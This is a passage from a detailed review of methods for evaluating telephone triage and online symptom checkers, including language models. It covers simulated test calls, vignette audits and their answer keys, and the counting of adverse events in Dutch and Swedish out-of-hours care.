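
### Other test callers

Another Dutch study, from late 2003, had much better results. Five experienced simulated patients played 20 cases to nurses at four GP cooperatives. In 352 usable calls, nurses rated the urgency correctly in 69%, too low in 19% and too high in 12.5%, according to a comparison of such studies in *Performance of a new guideline for telephone triage in out-of-hours services* (Morreel, Philips and colleagues, 2020). Nurses gave a high urgency rating in 63 of the 83 calls about life-threatening or acute cases.

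The methods differed in ways that probably helped the nurses. The nurses had agreed to take part, although they didn't know which calls were tests. At the end of the call, the caller stopped acting and asked for the urgency level, which gave the nurse a chance to reflect that an ordinary call doesn't. The high-urgency cases were also true emergencies, which can be easier to recognise than a nosebleed with bruises.

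*Mystery shopping in health service evaluation* (Moriarty, McLeod and Dowell, 2003) describes a test of a pilot telephone service in New Zealand. Callers used four scripts, all written so that the patient should see a doctor. They made 101 calls, and the service could find its records for 85. Nurses recommended a doctor in about half of those, but the rate varied widely by script. All 20 callers who reported urinary symptoms got a referral, compared with three of the 30 who rang about a sick child. The child had the same illness each time, but callers mentioned the fever, the rash or the vomiting first, and all three referrals came when they started with the fever.

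Morreel and colleagues ran a pilot in Belgium in April 2017, before the country introduced a new triage guideline for its 1733 telephone line. Three GPs played ten patients in calls to 12 operators, who knew it was a test and had received about half a day's training. The operators chose the right urgency level in 35% of the 120 calls, too high a level in 39% and too low a level in 26%. They rated their confidence in the level they chose at 7.5 out of 10.

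The answer key may be partly at fault. For a chemical burn on the forearms, all 12 operators chose the protocol for exposure to chemicals, but the official answer was the protocol for problems with arms and legs. When every operator disagrees with the panel, the panel or the guideline deserves at least as much suspicion as the operators.

| Test calls | Scripts that needed urgent care | What counted as correct | Correct |
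|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2001 (Moriarty and colleagues) | 4 | Referral to a doctor | 43 of 85 (51%) |
| Netherlands, 2003 | Life-threatening and acute cases among 20 | One of the top two urgency levels | 63 of 83 (76%) |
| Netherlands, published 2008 (Derkx and colleagues) | 3 | Seen the same evening | About 13 of 153 (9%) |
| Belgium, 2017 (Morreel and colleagues) | 2 | One of the top two urgency levels | 10 of 24 (42%) |

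The similarity Morreel and colleagues note between their 42% and the 2011 review's 46% means little, because their figure comes from only two scripts and the review's is an average of studies whose results ranged from 9% to 100%. The two scripts described a man with severe abdominal pain and a baby with heat stroke.

The newest test-call study is more encouraging. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, Fotland, Berge and colleagues (2026) had simulated callers present 15 cases to 22 Norwegian nurses. The nurses used their usual equipment in October 2022 and a program that suggested questions five months later. Triage was optimal in 222 of 320 calls (69%) with the usual equipment and in 75% with the program. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had trained the program on the same 15 cases.

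The nurses were volunteers who had a timetable of the test calls, so the results probably reflect something close to their best work. They still omitted or skimped on parts of the medical assessment in 16% to 43% of calls, depending on the part. As in the Netherlands, the outcome was often better than the questioning.

### Doctors listening to real calls

In *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) used recordings of Danish calls from late 2016. They drew 806 calls at random and another 405 from a group they called high-risk, patients aged 30 or over with abdominal pain. Students beeped out identifying details, and 24 physicians rated the triage on a seven-point scale, with one physician rating each call.

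The physicians found under-triage in 44 of the random calls (5.5%) and 32 of the high-risk calls (7.9%). In the high-risk group, the rate was 13.2% at night and 6.4% during the day and evening. Nurses using decision-support software under-triaged about half as often as GPs working without it, and over-triaged about four times as often. The design can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of profession or region.

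The 92% safety figure for high-risk calls is closer to an average for one difficult complaint than to a success rate in emergencies, so it supports the older review's 89% less than it appears to. The "high-risk" calls here were about abdominal pain, which can be caused by a heart attack or a torn aorta but usually isn't. Graversen and colleagues acknowledge that their age limit may have let in many low-risk calls.

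More recent studies of real calls have mostly judged triage by what patients did next. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* (2026) reports under-triage in 110 of 2,232 calls (4.9%), based on emergency department visits within 72 hours. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compares triage in 98,946 English calls with emergency attendances and hospital admissions in the next 24 hours.

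The result depends on how long after the call patients are followed. Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances*, cite a study in which 8.6% of patients judged not to need an ambulance were in hospital within a day, 10.5% within a week and 12.0% within 30 days. An admission three weeks later may be unrelated to the call. Burns and colleagues found 14 usable studies of real callers, published from 2017 to 2023, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome.

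### Why urgent test calls go worse than urgent real ones

Case mix can't explain the gap between 89% and 46%, because both figures describe only urgent calls. *p* is therefore 1, and the second half of the formula is zero.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different services and illnesses. In six of the ten test-call studies, callers rang emergency departments or urgent care centres, and all six studies appeared between 1989 and 1995. The real urgent calls included calls to an ambulance service about heart attacks, made by people who had already decided it was an emergency. The lowest result among the test-call studies, 9%, also matches the result for the three urgent Dutch scripts. If the 9% comes from those scripts, that one study supplied about a fifth of all the test calls, and the average without it would be about 55%.

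Scripted calls can also be harder than real ones. Derkx and colleagues deliberately made the danger depend on one answer. In New Zealand, the first version of the chest pain script alarmed the nurses so much that callers had to persuade them, while staying in character, not to send an ambulance. Moriarty and colleagues changed the nature and site of the pain, and referrals fell from six out of six to six out of ten. The numbers are tiny, but they show how a script's author can set the failure rate even when the service does nothing differently.

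The educational lead at Harmoni, a large British out-of-hours provider, objected to the rule that test callers volunteer nothing. In a response that the BMJ (2008) published online, the lead argued that a worried parent asked to tell the story from the start would be most unlikely to leave out an alarming symptom such as a fit. Derkx and colleagues answered that some patients are hesitant and that many don't know which facts matter. Both points seem right, but for different scripts. A parent who has seen the swelling on a boy's head would probably mention it, while someone with a fever may well not think of the tablets they stopped taking last week.

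Withheld facts can't fully explain the errors, though, because staff also made mistakes when they had the facts. In six of the Dutch fever calls, the caller mentioned Malarone, an antimalarial drug, and a GP rang back. Four of the six GPs still recommended self-care. In New Zealand, some nurses typed a history of rheumatic fever into the comments box and then answered "no" to the software's question about it. In the Dutch study, the centre that asked the largest share of the obligatory questions, 42%, got only 52% of its outcomes right.

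How studies define an error probably explains much of the difference between results from test calls and real calls. Fotland and colleagues used the same seven-point scale as Graversen and colleagues, which separates mild from moderate and severe under-triage. In the first round of Norwegian calls, 49 of 320 (15%) were under-triaged, but only six (2%) moderately or severely. Graversen and colleagues didn't count mild under-triage. By their definition, the Norwegian test calls had less under-triage than the Danish real calls, so test calls don't always make a service look bad. Scoring a script against one correct answer leaves no category for mild errors, while a doctor reviewing a real call can accept several decisions as reasonable.

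The last possible explanation is that the 89% is too high. A doctor listening to a recording hears only what came up in the call. If nobody asked about a head injury, the doctor may not hear about it, and the advice to give paracetamol sounds fine. Some errors on real calls don't show up in later records either, because the patient recovers anyway or goes to another hospital. Graversen and colleagues also excluded 77 calls, some for lack of information, that their physicians couldn't rate or had no reason to rate. These may include some of the worst-handled calls.

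Even in Dutch studies that checked real calls against later diagnoses, sensitivity after override was only 0.54 for breathlessness, though it was 0.86 for chest pain. No evidence supports a single true rate of correct triage for urgent calls. Services seem to do fairly well when the caller describes something that sounds like an emergency, and badly when the caller won't mention the dangerous detail unless asked. The average for real calls includes more calls of the first kind, whereas test callers have mostly presented the second.

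### What a test caller can and cannot find out

The main advantage of a test call is that the researcher knows what the adviser failed to discover. Test calls also allow a fair comparison between services, since each one gets the same patient. Derkx and colleagues calculated that presenting seven cases three times each was enough to compare the quality of centres with a reliability of 0.9. The centres performed similarly, getting 43% to 67% of outcomes right. Repeating the cases after a change can also reveal side effects. In Norway, nurses became worse at establishing where the patient was when they used a new program that had no question about location.

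Test calls also show that callers' satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was right. The New Zealand callers were very complimentary about the nurses, even though the nurses had wrongly advised about half of the callers to look after themselves.

Test callers find it hard to fake fear or a struggle for breath, and the company running the New Zealand service pointed out that the study could hardly have captured real anxiety. One required question in the Dutch study was whether the child could touch his forehead to his knees, which a caller with no child in the room can only answer from a script. Simulated users in tests of language models have the same limitation. In Belgium, the GPs who played the patients may also have unintentionally steered operators towards the right answer.

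It is also slow and expensive. For their two rounds, Fotland and colleagues needed trained performers, nurses freed from normal duties for a day at a time, and a payment to the centres of about $158 per nurse per day. They set the size of the study by what they could afford. This is why most such studies have so few scripts, which is a more serious weakness than the number of calls suggests. In Norway, the case accounted for 42% of the variation in medical quality scores and the nurse for only 17%. If results cluster by case to that degree, *n* calls spread over cases with *m* calls each are worth only about

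*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.42)

independent calls. For the 153 urgent Dutch calls, 51 to a script, that comes to about seven. The Norwegian figure may not carry over to Dutch triage decisions, but the narrow confidence interval around the 46% ignores this clustering and is certainly too narrow.

Researchers have also handled the deception differently. Moriarty and colleagues obtained ethics committee approval and decided against recording because a tape could be used against a nurse. As a result, they could not check how closely callers had kept to the script. Derkx and colleagues recorded every call and listed ethical approval as not needed. Any test call also occupies a line that a sick person may be trying to reach.

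A test call can show that a nurse missed a boy's head injury, but not what would have happened to him, because nobody in a test call is ill. The study ends when the caller hangs up, whereas a real patient who feels worse may ring again or go to hospital regardless of the advice. Huibers and colleagues note that most conditions don't deteriorate quickly, so there is often time to correct a wrong decision.

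## Written cases used to test symptom checkers

Researchers can test an automated service by typing in a written case and noting what the service recommends, which takes far less time than making test calls. In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (2021), Ceney, Tolond and colleagues completed 548 runs on 12 symptom checkers in under three weeks, at about two minutes a run, whereas the Dutch test calls took a year.

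Most audits that use written cases build on *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), a test of 23 free symptom checkers on 45 cases. Researchers have since reused these cases to test apps, lay people and language models, so the peculiarities of those cases have shaped much of what is known about symptom checkers.

### How a case becomes a score

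One of the 45 cases describes a 64-year-old man who has had chest pain for a day. He feels pressure behind the breastbone, 8 out of 10 in severity, with sweating and shortness of breath. Tylenol helped at first. He has already been to his doctor, and an ECG there showed the pattern of a major heart attack. The correct advice is to seek emergency care.

An auditor starts by choosing the illnesses. Semigran and colleagues took 45 cases from teaching materials and other medical resources: 15 that needed emergency care, 15 that needed a doctor less urgently, and 15 that people could manage themselves. Hill, Sim and Mills (2020), in *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, adapted 30 of these and added 18, some about illnesses specific to Australia. Ceney and colleagues dropped Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which isn't common in Britain, and added six cases, including depression and Covid-19.

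Each case then needs a correct disposition, which two or three doctors usually set by rating the cases and discussing their disagreements. Their answers can go out of date. For example, Hill and colleagues changed a clot in the leg from "emergency" to "urgent" because doctors could by then treat it with tablets.

A symptom checker's score can depend more on which doctors write the answer key than on which app is tested. In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, El-Osta and colleagues (2022) tested the app Healthily on 139 cases. A panel at the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote the cases and the answers, and three outside GPs answered the same cases. The two groups agreed on 69% of the emergencies but only 36% of the self-care cases. The researchers merged the answers into a third key, which used the most urgent suggestion for each case. Healthily scored 43% on the College's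 key and 62% on the merged one. The researchers also tested Ada and Babylon, but the published study leaves them out. Ada fell from 61% to 42% and Babylon from 58% to 45%, so changing the answer key moved Healthily from last to first.

Someone then types each case into the symptom checker. Most tools ask questions that the case doesn't answer, such as whether the man with chest pain takes blood thinners. The typist can guess, skip the question or choose "not sure", and the choice may change the advice. Some researchers decide such answers beforehand. El-Osta and colleagues told typists to assume that every patient was a non-smoker with no significant medical history. For *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues had two doctors add details that they expected the apps to ask about, such as when the symptoms began.

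A case is hard to score when a tool gives two answers or none. Buoy Health's advice for the appendicitis case ranged from self-care for a rotavirus infection to the emergency department for appendicitis. Hill and colleagues called such cases unassessable and left them out. When an app gave different advice for different diagnoses, Semigran and colleagues used the most urgent advice, while Schmieding and colleagues used the advice for the diagnosis listed first.

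Ceney and colleagues attempted 600 runs, and 52 failed: 45 because of age limits, six because the tool didn't cover the symptoms, and one because the system broke down. They left the failures out of their percentages. Ten of their tools gave full triage advice, so 500 triage results were possible. They scored 449 and found 259 correct, or 58%. Counting every missing result as wrong would lower the figure to 52%. Turning away a child's case does less harm than giving bad advice, but it still leaves the parent without help.

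Language models bring a further problem because their answers are long and hedged. The appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis* describes how Semigran's group gave the 45 cases to ChatGPT, mostly using its December 2022 version. If the first reply left the urgency unclear, the researchers asked how quickly to seek care, and then sometimes whether to go to the emergency department. ChatGPT said that a woman with a flare-up of chronic lung disease should go there if she had difficulty breathing, and could otherwise make an appointment. The researchers marked this correct because the case mentions shortness of breath. A stricter marker could have failed it, and not every user would think to ask about the emergency department.

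### Did the tools improve after 2015?

Semigran and colleagues found that the triage advice was correct in 57% of 532 results, with individual tools ranging from 33% to 78%. Three later audits found similar overall percentages, although their cases and categories differ somewhat. The 2022 row leaves out five tools that never recommended self-care.

| Audit, by year of publication | Tools giving triage advice | Cases | Correct overall | Correct in emergencies | Correct in self-care cases |
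|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 15 | 45 | 57% | 80% | 33% |
| Australia, 2020 | 19 | 48 | 49% | 63% | 40% |
| Britain, 2021 | 10 | 50 | 58% | 71% | 49% |
| Germany, 2022 | 17 | 45 | 59% | 57% | 46% |

An Australian government scholarship supported Hill's work. Doctorlink, which makes one of the tools, paid for the British study, and its employees commented on the manuscript, though the researchers kept the final say. In that study, Ceney and colleagues report as a headline result that 51% of the advice would have used more services than national guidelines recommend. This is doubtful, because their own triage figures show that at most 112 of 449 results (25%) could have been over-triaged.

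The German study by Schmieding and colleagues is the best evidence on whether the tools improved, because it reran Semigran's 45 cases in 2020. Median accuracy across all 22 tools was 56%, compared with 59% five years earlier. Among tools able to recommend self-care, errors shifted toward advising too little care, as correct advice in emergencies fell from 79% to 57% and the share of other cases wrongly sent to emergency care fell from 25% to 8%.

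This looks more like a higher threshold for sending people to emergency care than a loss of skill. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 users had an emergency, the 2015 tools would miss about 10 emergencies and send 238 other people to emergency care needlessly. The 2020 tools would miss 21 and needlessly send 76. They would avoid about 15 false alarms for each extra miss, so by the reckoning used earlier for Dutch chest pain calls, the later tools are better unless a missed emergency is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say that missing a heart attack or acute liver failure is that bad.

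The two samples also contain mostly different tools. Schmieding and colleagues could find only eight of the original 15, and five of those eight had become more accurate overall.

*Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025) reports better results. The four checkers tested recognised 77% of emergencies on average, with a mean specificity of 83%. Ada, one of the four, recognised 93%, with a specificity of 90%. But the researchers chose these four because they had done well before, and took 90% of the 51 cases from earlier published evaluations. Schmieding and colleagues had warned that developers might have trained their apps on the published cases. This problem is worse for language models.

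Systematic reviews have also found low diagnostic accuracy. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covered ten studies and 48 tools, and half of the studies used real patients or their records. The tools listed the correct diagnosis first in only 19% to 38% of cases. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers and colleagues, 2019) reported that doctors listed the correct diagnosis first in 72% of Semigran's cases, compared with 34% for the checkers. A 2023 review by Riboli-Sasco and colleagues found low accuracy, large differences between tools, and mostly weak studies.

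Wallace and colleagues put triage accuracy at 49% to 90%, but the 90% figure is misleading. It comes from a comparison of eight apps on 200 cases by researchers at the company that makes Ada. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) gives an average accuracy of 26% for the same study. Wallace and colleagues probably used the study's safety score, mentioned earlier, which accepts advice one level too low, while the later review counted only exact matches on a six-level scale.

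### From textbook cases to real posts

Written cases describe patients differently from how patients describe themselves. The way *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* sorts Semigran's 45 cases implies that at least 30 contain examination findings or test results. Doctors also tend to write cases with the diagnosis in mind and include the details that point to it. The malaria case, for example, mentions a trip to Central America, mosquito bites and antimalarial tablets the patient had stopped taking. In the Dutch test calls, by contrast, callers mentioned their tablets only if asked.

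In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by drawing cases from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer medical questions. They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 and read 526 of them, in random order, to find 45 usable ones. They used quotas to keep the mix of symptoms close to what people enter into symptom checkers, including, for example, five posts about muscle or bone pain and one about chest pain. They corrected typing errors and units but otherwise left the wording alone. Two doctors set the correct level for each post.

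The 12 symptom checkers ranked very differently on the new cases. NHS 111's online service rose from eighth to joint first, and Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh. The rank correlation between the two lists is about −0.3, so choosing a checker by its textbook results would have worked no better on the real posts than picking one at random.

Forum posts are still a filtered sample. Few people with crushing chest pain post on Reddit. The researchers also excluded posts with too little detail, such as a single sentence about foot pain, though many real users may type no more than that.

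### Lay people, checkers and language models on the same posts

Kopka and colleagues also gave the posts to 198 lay people and five language models. Overall accuracy was higher on the posts than on Semigran's cases for the symptom checkers (68% against 49%) and the models (68% against 58%), and about the same for lay people (62% and 61%). The mix of urgency levels also differed between the two sets, so the higher scores may not mean that real posts are easier for software. The published percentages are consistent with two emergencies, 30 cases for a non-urgent doctor's visit and 13 for self-care. The last row of the table shows the score for giving the same answer to all 45 cases.

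| Who gave the advice | Emergency (2 cases) | Non-emergency (30) | Self-care (13) | All 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 79% | 73% | 35% | 62% |
| Symptom checkers | 75% | 76% | 47% | 68% |
| Language models, November 2023 | 50% | 95% | 6% | 68% |
| "See a doctor, not urgently" every time | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

The language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave that one answer almost every time. If their accuracy at each level had stayed the same as on Semigran's cases, the new mix of levels alone would have raised their score from 58% to 67%. Almost none of their improvement came from the real posts being easier.

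For the checkers, the mix explains only about three of the 19 points. Some of the rest may come from generous scoring. Two students entered each post into each checker, and the researchers counted the result as correct if either student got the right advice, whereas the older results came from one person's entries.

Two emergencies are too few to show how often a tool misses them. Semigran's equal split across urgency levels is unrealistic, but it provides 15 emergencies. A better test would draw on real cases, include extra emergencies, report results for each urgency level separately, and then weight the levels by how common they are among users.

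Newer guidance doesn't quite settle this. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, proposed 15 requirements for vignette tests. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, set out a full procedure. They recommend at least 45 cases in realistic proportions, which with the Reddit mix would again mean about two emergencies. They also advise dropping cases on which generally accurate tools do no better than poor ones, and allow auditors to drop cases that no tool solves, unless doctors can solve them. Auditors ought always to keep emergencies that doctors can solve, such as a heart attack, even if every app misses them.

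In other comparisons too, each kind of adviser had its own weakness. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021), 91 lay people scored 61% on Semigran's cases and 15 checkers averaged 58%, but the checkers recognised more of the emergencies (81%, compared with 68%). The 2025 review by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel included 19 studies, and average accuracy in self-care cases was 42% for checkers, 36% for lay people and 11% for language models. The models' low score matters because the people who most need help are probably those wondering whether they need a doctor at all.

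Those models are several generations old, and not all newer ones err on the side of caution. GPT-5-mini, for example, under-triaged cases in AcuityBench. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025) compares ChatGPT and Gemini with NHS 111's online service, and 90% of all the results were correct. The reported errors are consistent with ten cases and one mistake by each service, which would be too few cases to show whether any service is better than the others. Both chatbots over-triaged a kidney infection. NHS 111 offered a call from a nurse to a patient with acute glaucoma, an eye emergency, which counted as under-triage even though the nurse might well have sent the patient to hospital. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (2026), which used Japanese cases, reports that making a model's answers more repeatable did not stop it from under-triaging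 patients with warning signs.

### Who types, and which cases get left out

The two students in the Reddit study typed the same posts into the same 12 checkers and got different advice. The advice was at least as urgent as the doctors' answer 84% of the time for one student and 92% for the other. Over-triage made up 53% of the errors in one set of results and 74% in the other. The reported agreement of 0.605 is for the average of the two students' results. Applying the formula given earlier for averaging experts' ratings gives a reliability of only about 0.43 for a single student.

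In most audits, one person entered all the cases. In the Australian study this was an investigator who already knew the cases, and in the German one it was a research assistant who wasn't a native English speaker. Kopka and Feufel report that when a case doesn't answer a symptom checker's question, clinicians tend to use their own judgment, while lay people guess or ignore the question. This difference may affect diagnosis more than triage. When El-Osta and colleagues compared cases entered by two lay people and four experts, the diagnoses listed first differed clearly, but the triage advice did not.

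Entering more symptoms can make the result worse. Hill and colleagues entered chest pain, sweating and breathlessness into a checker from AARP, the American association for retired people, and it listed no possible causes. When they entered only chest pain, it listed 51, with heart attack second.

Meczner, Cohen and colleagues, most of them at the company behind Healthily, studied how much a symptom checker's score depends on who types in the case (*Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, 2024). Their rules allow typists to enter only symptoms stated in the case, or synonyms for them. Kopka and Feufel recommend these rules, at least two typists, and using the advice that most typists received, though a majority vote needs three. Strict rules make the test repeatable, but they also remove the confusion and half-remembered details that would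 affect what an ill person types.

Comparing tools is harder still when each one accepts different cases. Semigran's emergencies include a 12-year-old with appendicitis and a four-year-old with bloody diarrhoea, neither of whom an app for adults would accept. Ada's researchers report in *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* that some apps in their 200-case comparison excluded up to half of potential users for being too young, too old or pregnant. Kopka and colleagues adjust for this with a score that gives more weight to cases that few tools solve. The score makes comparisons fairer, but it can't show what an app would have advised for a child it excluded.

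Small samples also make the rankings uncertain. A tool that gets 60% of 45 cases right has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Semigran's best and worst tools were far enough apart to distinguish, but the order of those in the middle means little. It also helps to know who funded a study. The highest accuracy for any single tool in the 2025 review, Doctorlink's 90%, comes from a study that Doctorlink funded, and no other study in the review tested that tool.

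### When real patients use the tools

Symptom checkers diagnose written cases and real patients with similar accuracy. In the American, Australian and British audits, which used written cases, they listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% to 38% of runs. In two real-patient studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed, they did so for 38% of 214 low-priority emergency patients in Spain and 19% of 34 people with inflammatory arthritis in Britain.

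Both methods also find a lot of over-triage. Hill and colleagues cite a study in a British general practice in which a self-assessment tool gave more urgent advice than the GP in 56% of cases and less urgent advice in 5%. For minor illness, vignettes may even overstate the tools' accuracy. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of checkers in use, in which the checkers advised users to see a professional in about 85% of episodes. Even if half of those users needed care and the checker identified every one of them, it would have advised self-care for only 30% of the others. If a fifth needed care and it identified 90% of them, that figure drops to 16%. In the vignette audits, the figure was 33% to 49%.

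Results with patients vary widely too. In the 2025 review, studies in which patients entered their own symptoms produced both the lowest and the highest accuracy in self-care cases, 0% and 74%. One study recruited emergency department patients, who had already decided they needed help. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, because a symptom checker is meant for people at home who haven't decided. Of the studies in the reviews they examined, only two recruited from the general population without restricting the topic, and each checked the diagnosis or need for care in fewer than 200 people. A third study, which seems to have used a panel of doctors, was on Babylon's website and disappeared after the company went bankrupt in 2023.

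Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues calculated what a proper study would take. They assume that 0.5% of the episodes for which people use a checker are acute and life-threatening, and that the checker classifies 90% of these correctly. Estimating that 90% to within about five percentage points takes 310 such episodes, and finding them means following

310 / 0.005 = 62,000 episodes.

They would hold language models to the same standard. The arithmetic is sound, but no study has come close to that size, and they concede that a funder might ask whether a study that large would be worth the cost. They accept vignettes as bench tests for improving a product, and Schmieding and colleagues point out that apps change too often for slow clinical studies to keep up.

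An easy way to include more emergencies in a test is to start from cases that went wrong. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) describes a test on real patients whose incorrect triage had been reported to the authorities. The symptom checker chose the right level in 91% of these cases, and its advice was safe in 94%. These cases are harder than most textbook ones, at least for people. But whoever writes up such a case knows what the original adviser missed and can easily make it too prominent. The comparison is also biased against human advisers, because the test included only cases that a human had got wrong.

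## How harm after remote advice is found and counted

Besides supplying test cases, reports of patients harmed after wrong advice can be counted to estimate how often harm occurs. The best-known safety figure for Dutch out-of-hours care comes from such a count, in which 0.006% of contacts led to a serious adverse event, meaning an unintended event that ends in death or severe harm. Missed cardiovascular emergencies account for 46% of these events. In the Dutch recordings described earlier, one in seven callers with a life-threatening cause of chest discomfort got a low urgency level. Both figures can be right, because a wrong urgency level rarely ends in a reported death.

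### Where the 0.006% comes from

*Missed Acute Coronary Syndrome During Telephone Triage at Out-of-Hours Primary Care* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2022) gives the figure as a share of all contacts with out-of-hours services and cites a 2018 study by Rutten, Kant and Giesen. That study used the health inspectorate's national collection of reports, according to *Dieper kijken bij calamiteiten op de HAP* (Gaal and Ouwendijk, 2018), a commentary by two medical advisers to the services in Nijmegen and Boxmeer. Dutch law requires services to report every serious adverse event at once and to investigate its causes.

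There were 240 events. About 73 were heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths, 19 were strokes and 19 were ruptured aortic aneurysms, which together make the 46%. The denominator can be checked by working backwards:

240 / 0.00006 = 4 million contacts.

Dutch out-of-hours services handle about four million contacts a year, so the rate makes sense if the 240 events came from a single year. *Naar minder dezelfde calamiteiten bij de HAP* (Van der Waerden, 2021), a trade magazine article, gives the same rate, expressed as six events per 100,000 contacts.

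Those 4 million contacts include sprained ankles, repeat calls, appointments and home visits. The events also include mistakes a GP made after the nurse had triaged the patient correctly. The 0.006% is therefore a rate for out-of-hours care as a whole, and a poor measure of how often telephone triage goes wrong when the caller is in danger. Erkelens and colleagues used a narrower denominator. They found 15 missed acute coronary syndromes in about 50,000 contacts for chest discomfort at nine services, or 0.03%, which is five times the overall rate even though it covers only one diagnosis.

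The nine services also allow a rough check on reporting. *Additional predictors of stroke and transient ischaemic attack in BEFAST positive patients*, from the same research project, puts their workload at about 300,000 calls a year. At the national rate, five years of calls should have produced about 90 serious adverse events, 27 of them heart attacks or cardiac deaths. The study's 15 is well below 27. The services may have been safer than average or may have recognised or reported fewer of their events, and the count alone can't show which.

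### From a wrong urgency to a reported death

In Wouters's study of 2,023 callers with chest discomfort, 26 had an acute coronary syndrome but received a low urgency rating. At that rate, 50,000 contacts would include about 640 such callers. Erkelens and colleagues found 15 missed cases, ten of which had received a low urgency rating. This suggests that for every reported case, roughly 64 callers with the same condition and the same wrong rating went unreported.

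Several things have to happen before a wrong urgency becomes a report:

reported harm = share of callers with the condition × share of those rated too low × share of those who come to severe harm × share of that harm reported.

For acute coronary syndrome, the first two shares are about 11% and 11.5%. The reported rate for low-urgency cases is ten in 50,000, so the product of the last two shares is about 1.6%. The published counts are consistent with 1.6% of the wrongly rated callers suffering severe harm and every case being reported, but also with 16% suffering severe harm and services reporting one case in ten.

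Only a small share of wrongly rated callers is likely to come to severe harm. Nearly all of those in Wouters's study were still due to see a doctor within three hours, and other callers ring back or go to hospital on their own. A low death count therefore reflects this later care as well as the quality of the original decision. If a service lost its same-evening appointments, deaths could rise even if its triage stayed the same.

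The other five missed cases had been rated as high urgency. In these cases, something went wrong later or help came too late, so a study of urgency levels would have counted all five decisions as correct.

### What services and tribunals hear about

A mandatory report depends on someone recognising that the patient came to harm and linking that harm to the earlier contact. The service may never learn that a caller died at home two days later or was admitted to a hospital elsewhere.

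Reviewing a sample of records can find harm that nobody complained about. In *Patient safety in out-of-hours primary care*, Smits, Huibers and colleagues (2010) searched 1,145 records from four Dutch services, and a panel of physicians confirmed 27 safety incidents, or 2.4%. This is about 400 times the officially reported rate of serious adverse events, 6 per 100,000, mainly because the panel counted incidents of any severity. Only eight had consequences for the patient, such as extra treatment or admission. At the official rate, a sample this size would contain 0.07 serious adverse events on average, so it could hardly have confirmed or refuted that rate. Record review is also limited to what the nurse wrote down.

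Sweden's national nurse-staffed advice line normally takes about 5 million calls a year. In *Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct*, Björkman, Engström and colleagues (2021) collected all the malpractice claims about the line and found 35 for 2011 to 2018, compared with 33 for the previous eight years. Ten patients died in the later cases and 13 in the earlier ones. The claims were reports of medical errors, which Swedish providers must make to a supervising authority under a no-fault system, not lawsuits.

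If the line took 5 million calls in each of the later years, that is less than one claim per million calls, about a seventieth of the Dutch rate. This difference is not a reliable measure of how safe the nurses are, because the Dutch count includes doctors' appointments and home visits, and Björkman and colleagues suspect that Swedish providers report only the most severe injuries. They cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of medical errors in Sweden are reported, though this covers the whole health service and presumably includes many errors that did little harm.

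Disciplinary complaints also cover only a small selection of cases. *Vijf lessen uit tuchtklachten over de huisartsenpost* (Venderink, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) found 71 complaints about Dutch out-of-hours care that tribunals upheld at least in part between January 2011 and April 2022. In five, a GP had diagnosed hyperventilation and failed to recognise it as a symptom of something else, such as a stroke. Tribunals judge whether a doctor's history-taking, examination and records were adequate, so they can uphold a complaint about careless work but may not uphold one about a reasonable decision that ended in death. A patient or relative must also have the energy to pursue a complaint.

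| Count | Events | Approximate denominator | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch mandatory reports | 240 deaths or severe injuries | 4 million contacts | 6 |
| Missed acute coronary syndrome, nine Dutch services | 15 | 50,000 contacts for chest discomfort | 30 |
| Dutch record review | 27 incidents of any severity | 1,145 records | 2,400 |
| Swedish malpractice claims, 2011–2018 | 35 | 40 million calls | 0.09 |
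| Dutch disciplinary complaints upheld, 2011–2022 | 71 | 45 million contacts | 0.16 |

The Swedish claims also suggest that the cause an investigation finds depends on who investigates. Until 2011, a national board did the root-cause analysis. Since then, providers have investigated their own cases. Before the change, the most common cause was a failure to listen to the caller (12 of 33 cases). Afterwards, it was the nurse's failure to follow the decision-support software (18 of 35 cases, up from seven). As remedies, revisions to guidelines or software fell from 13 cases to five, while measures aimed at individual nurses, mostly having them listen to their own calls, rose from none to 16.

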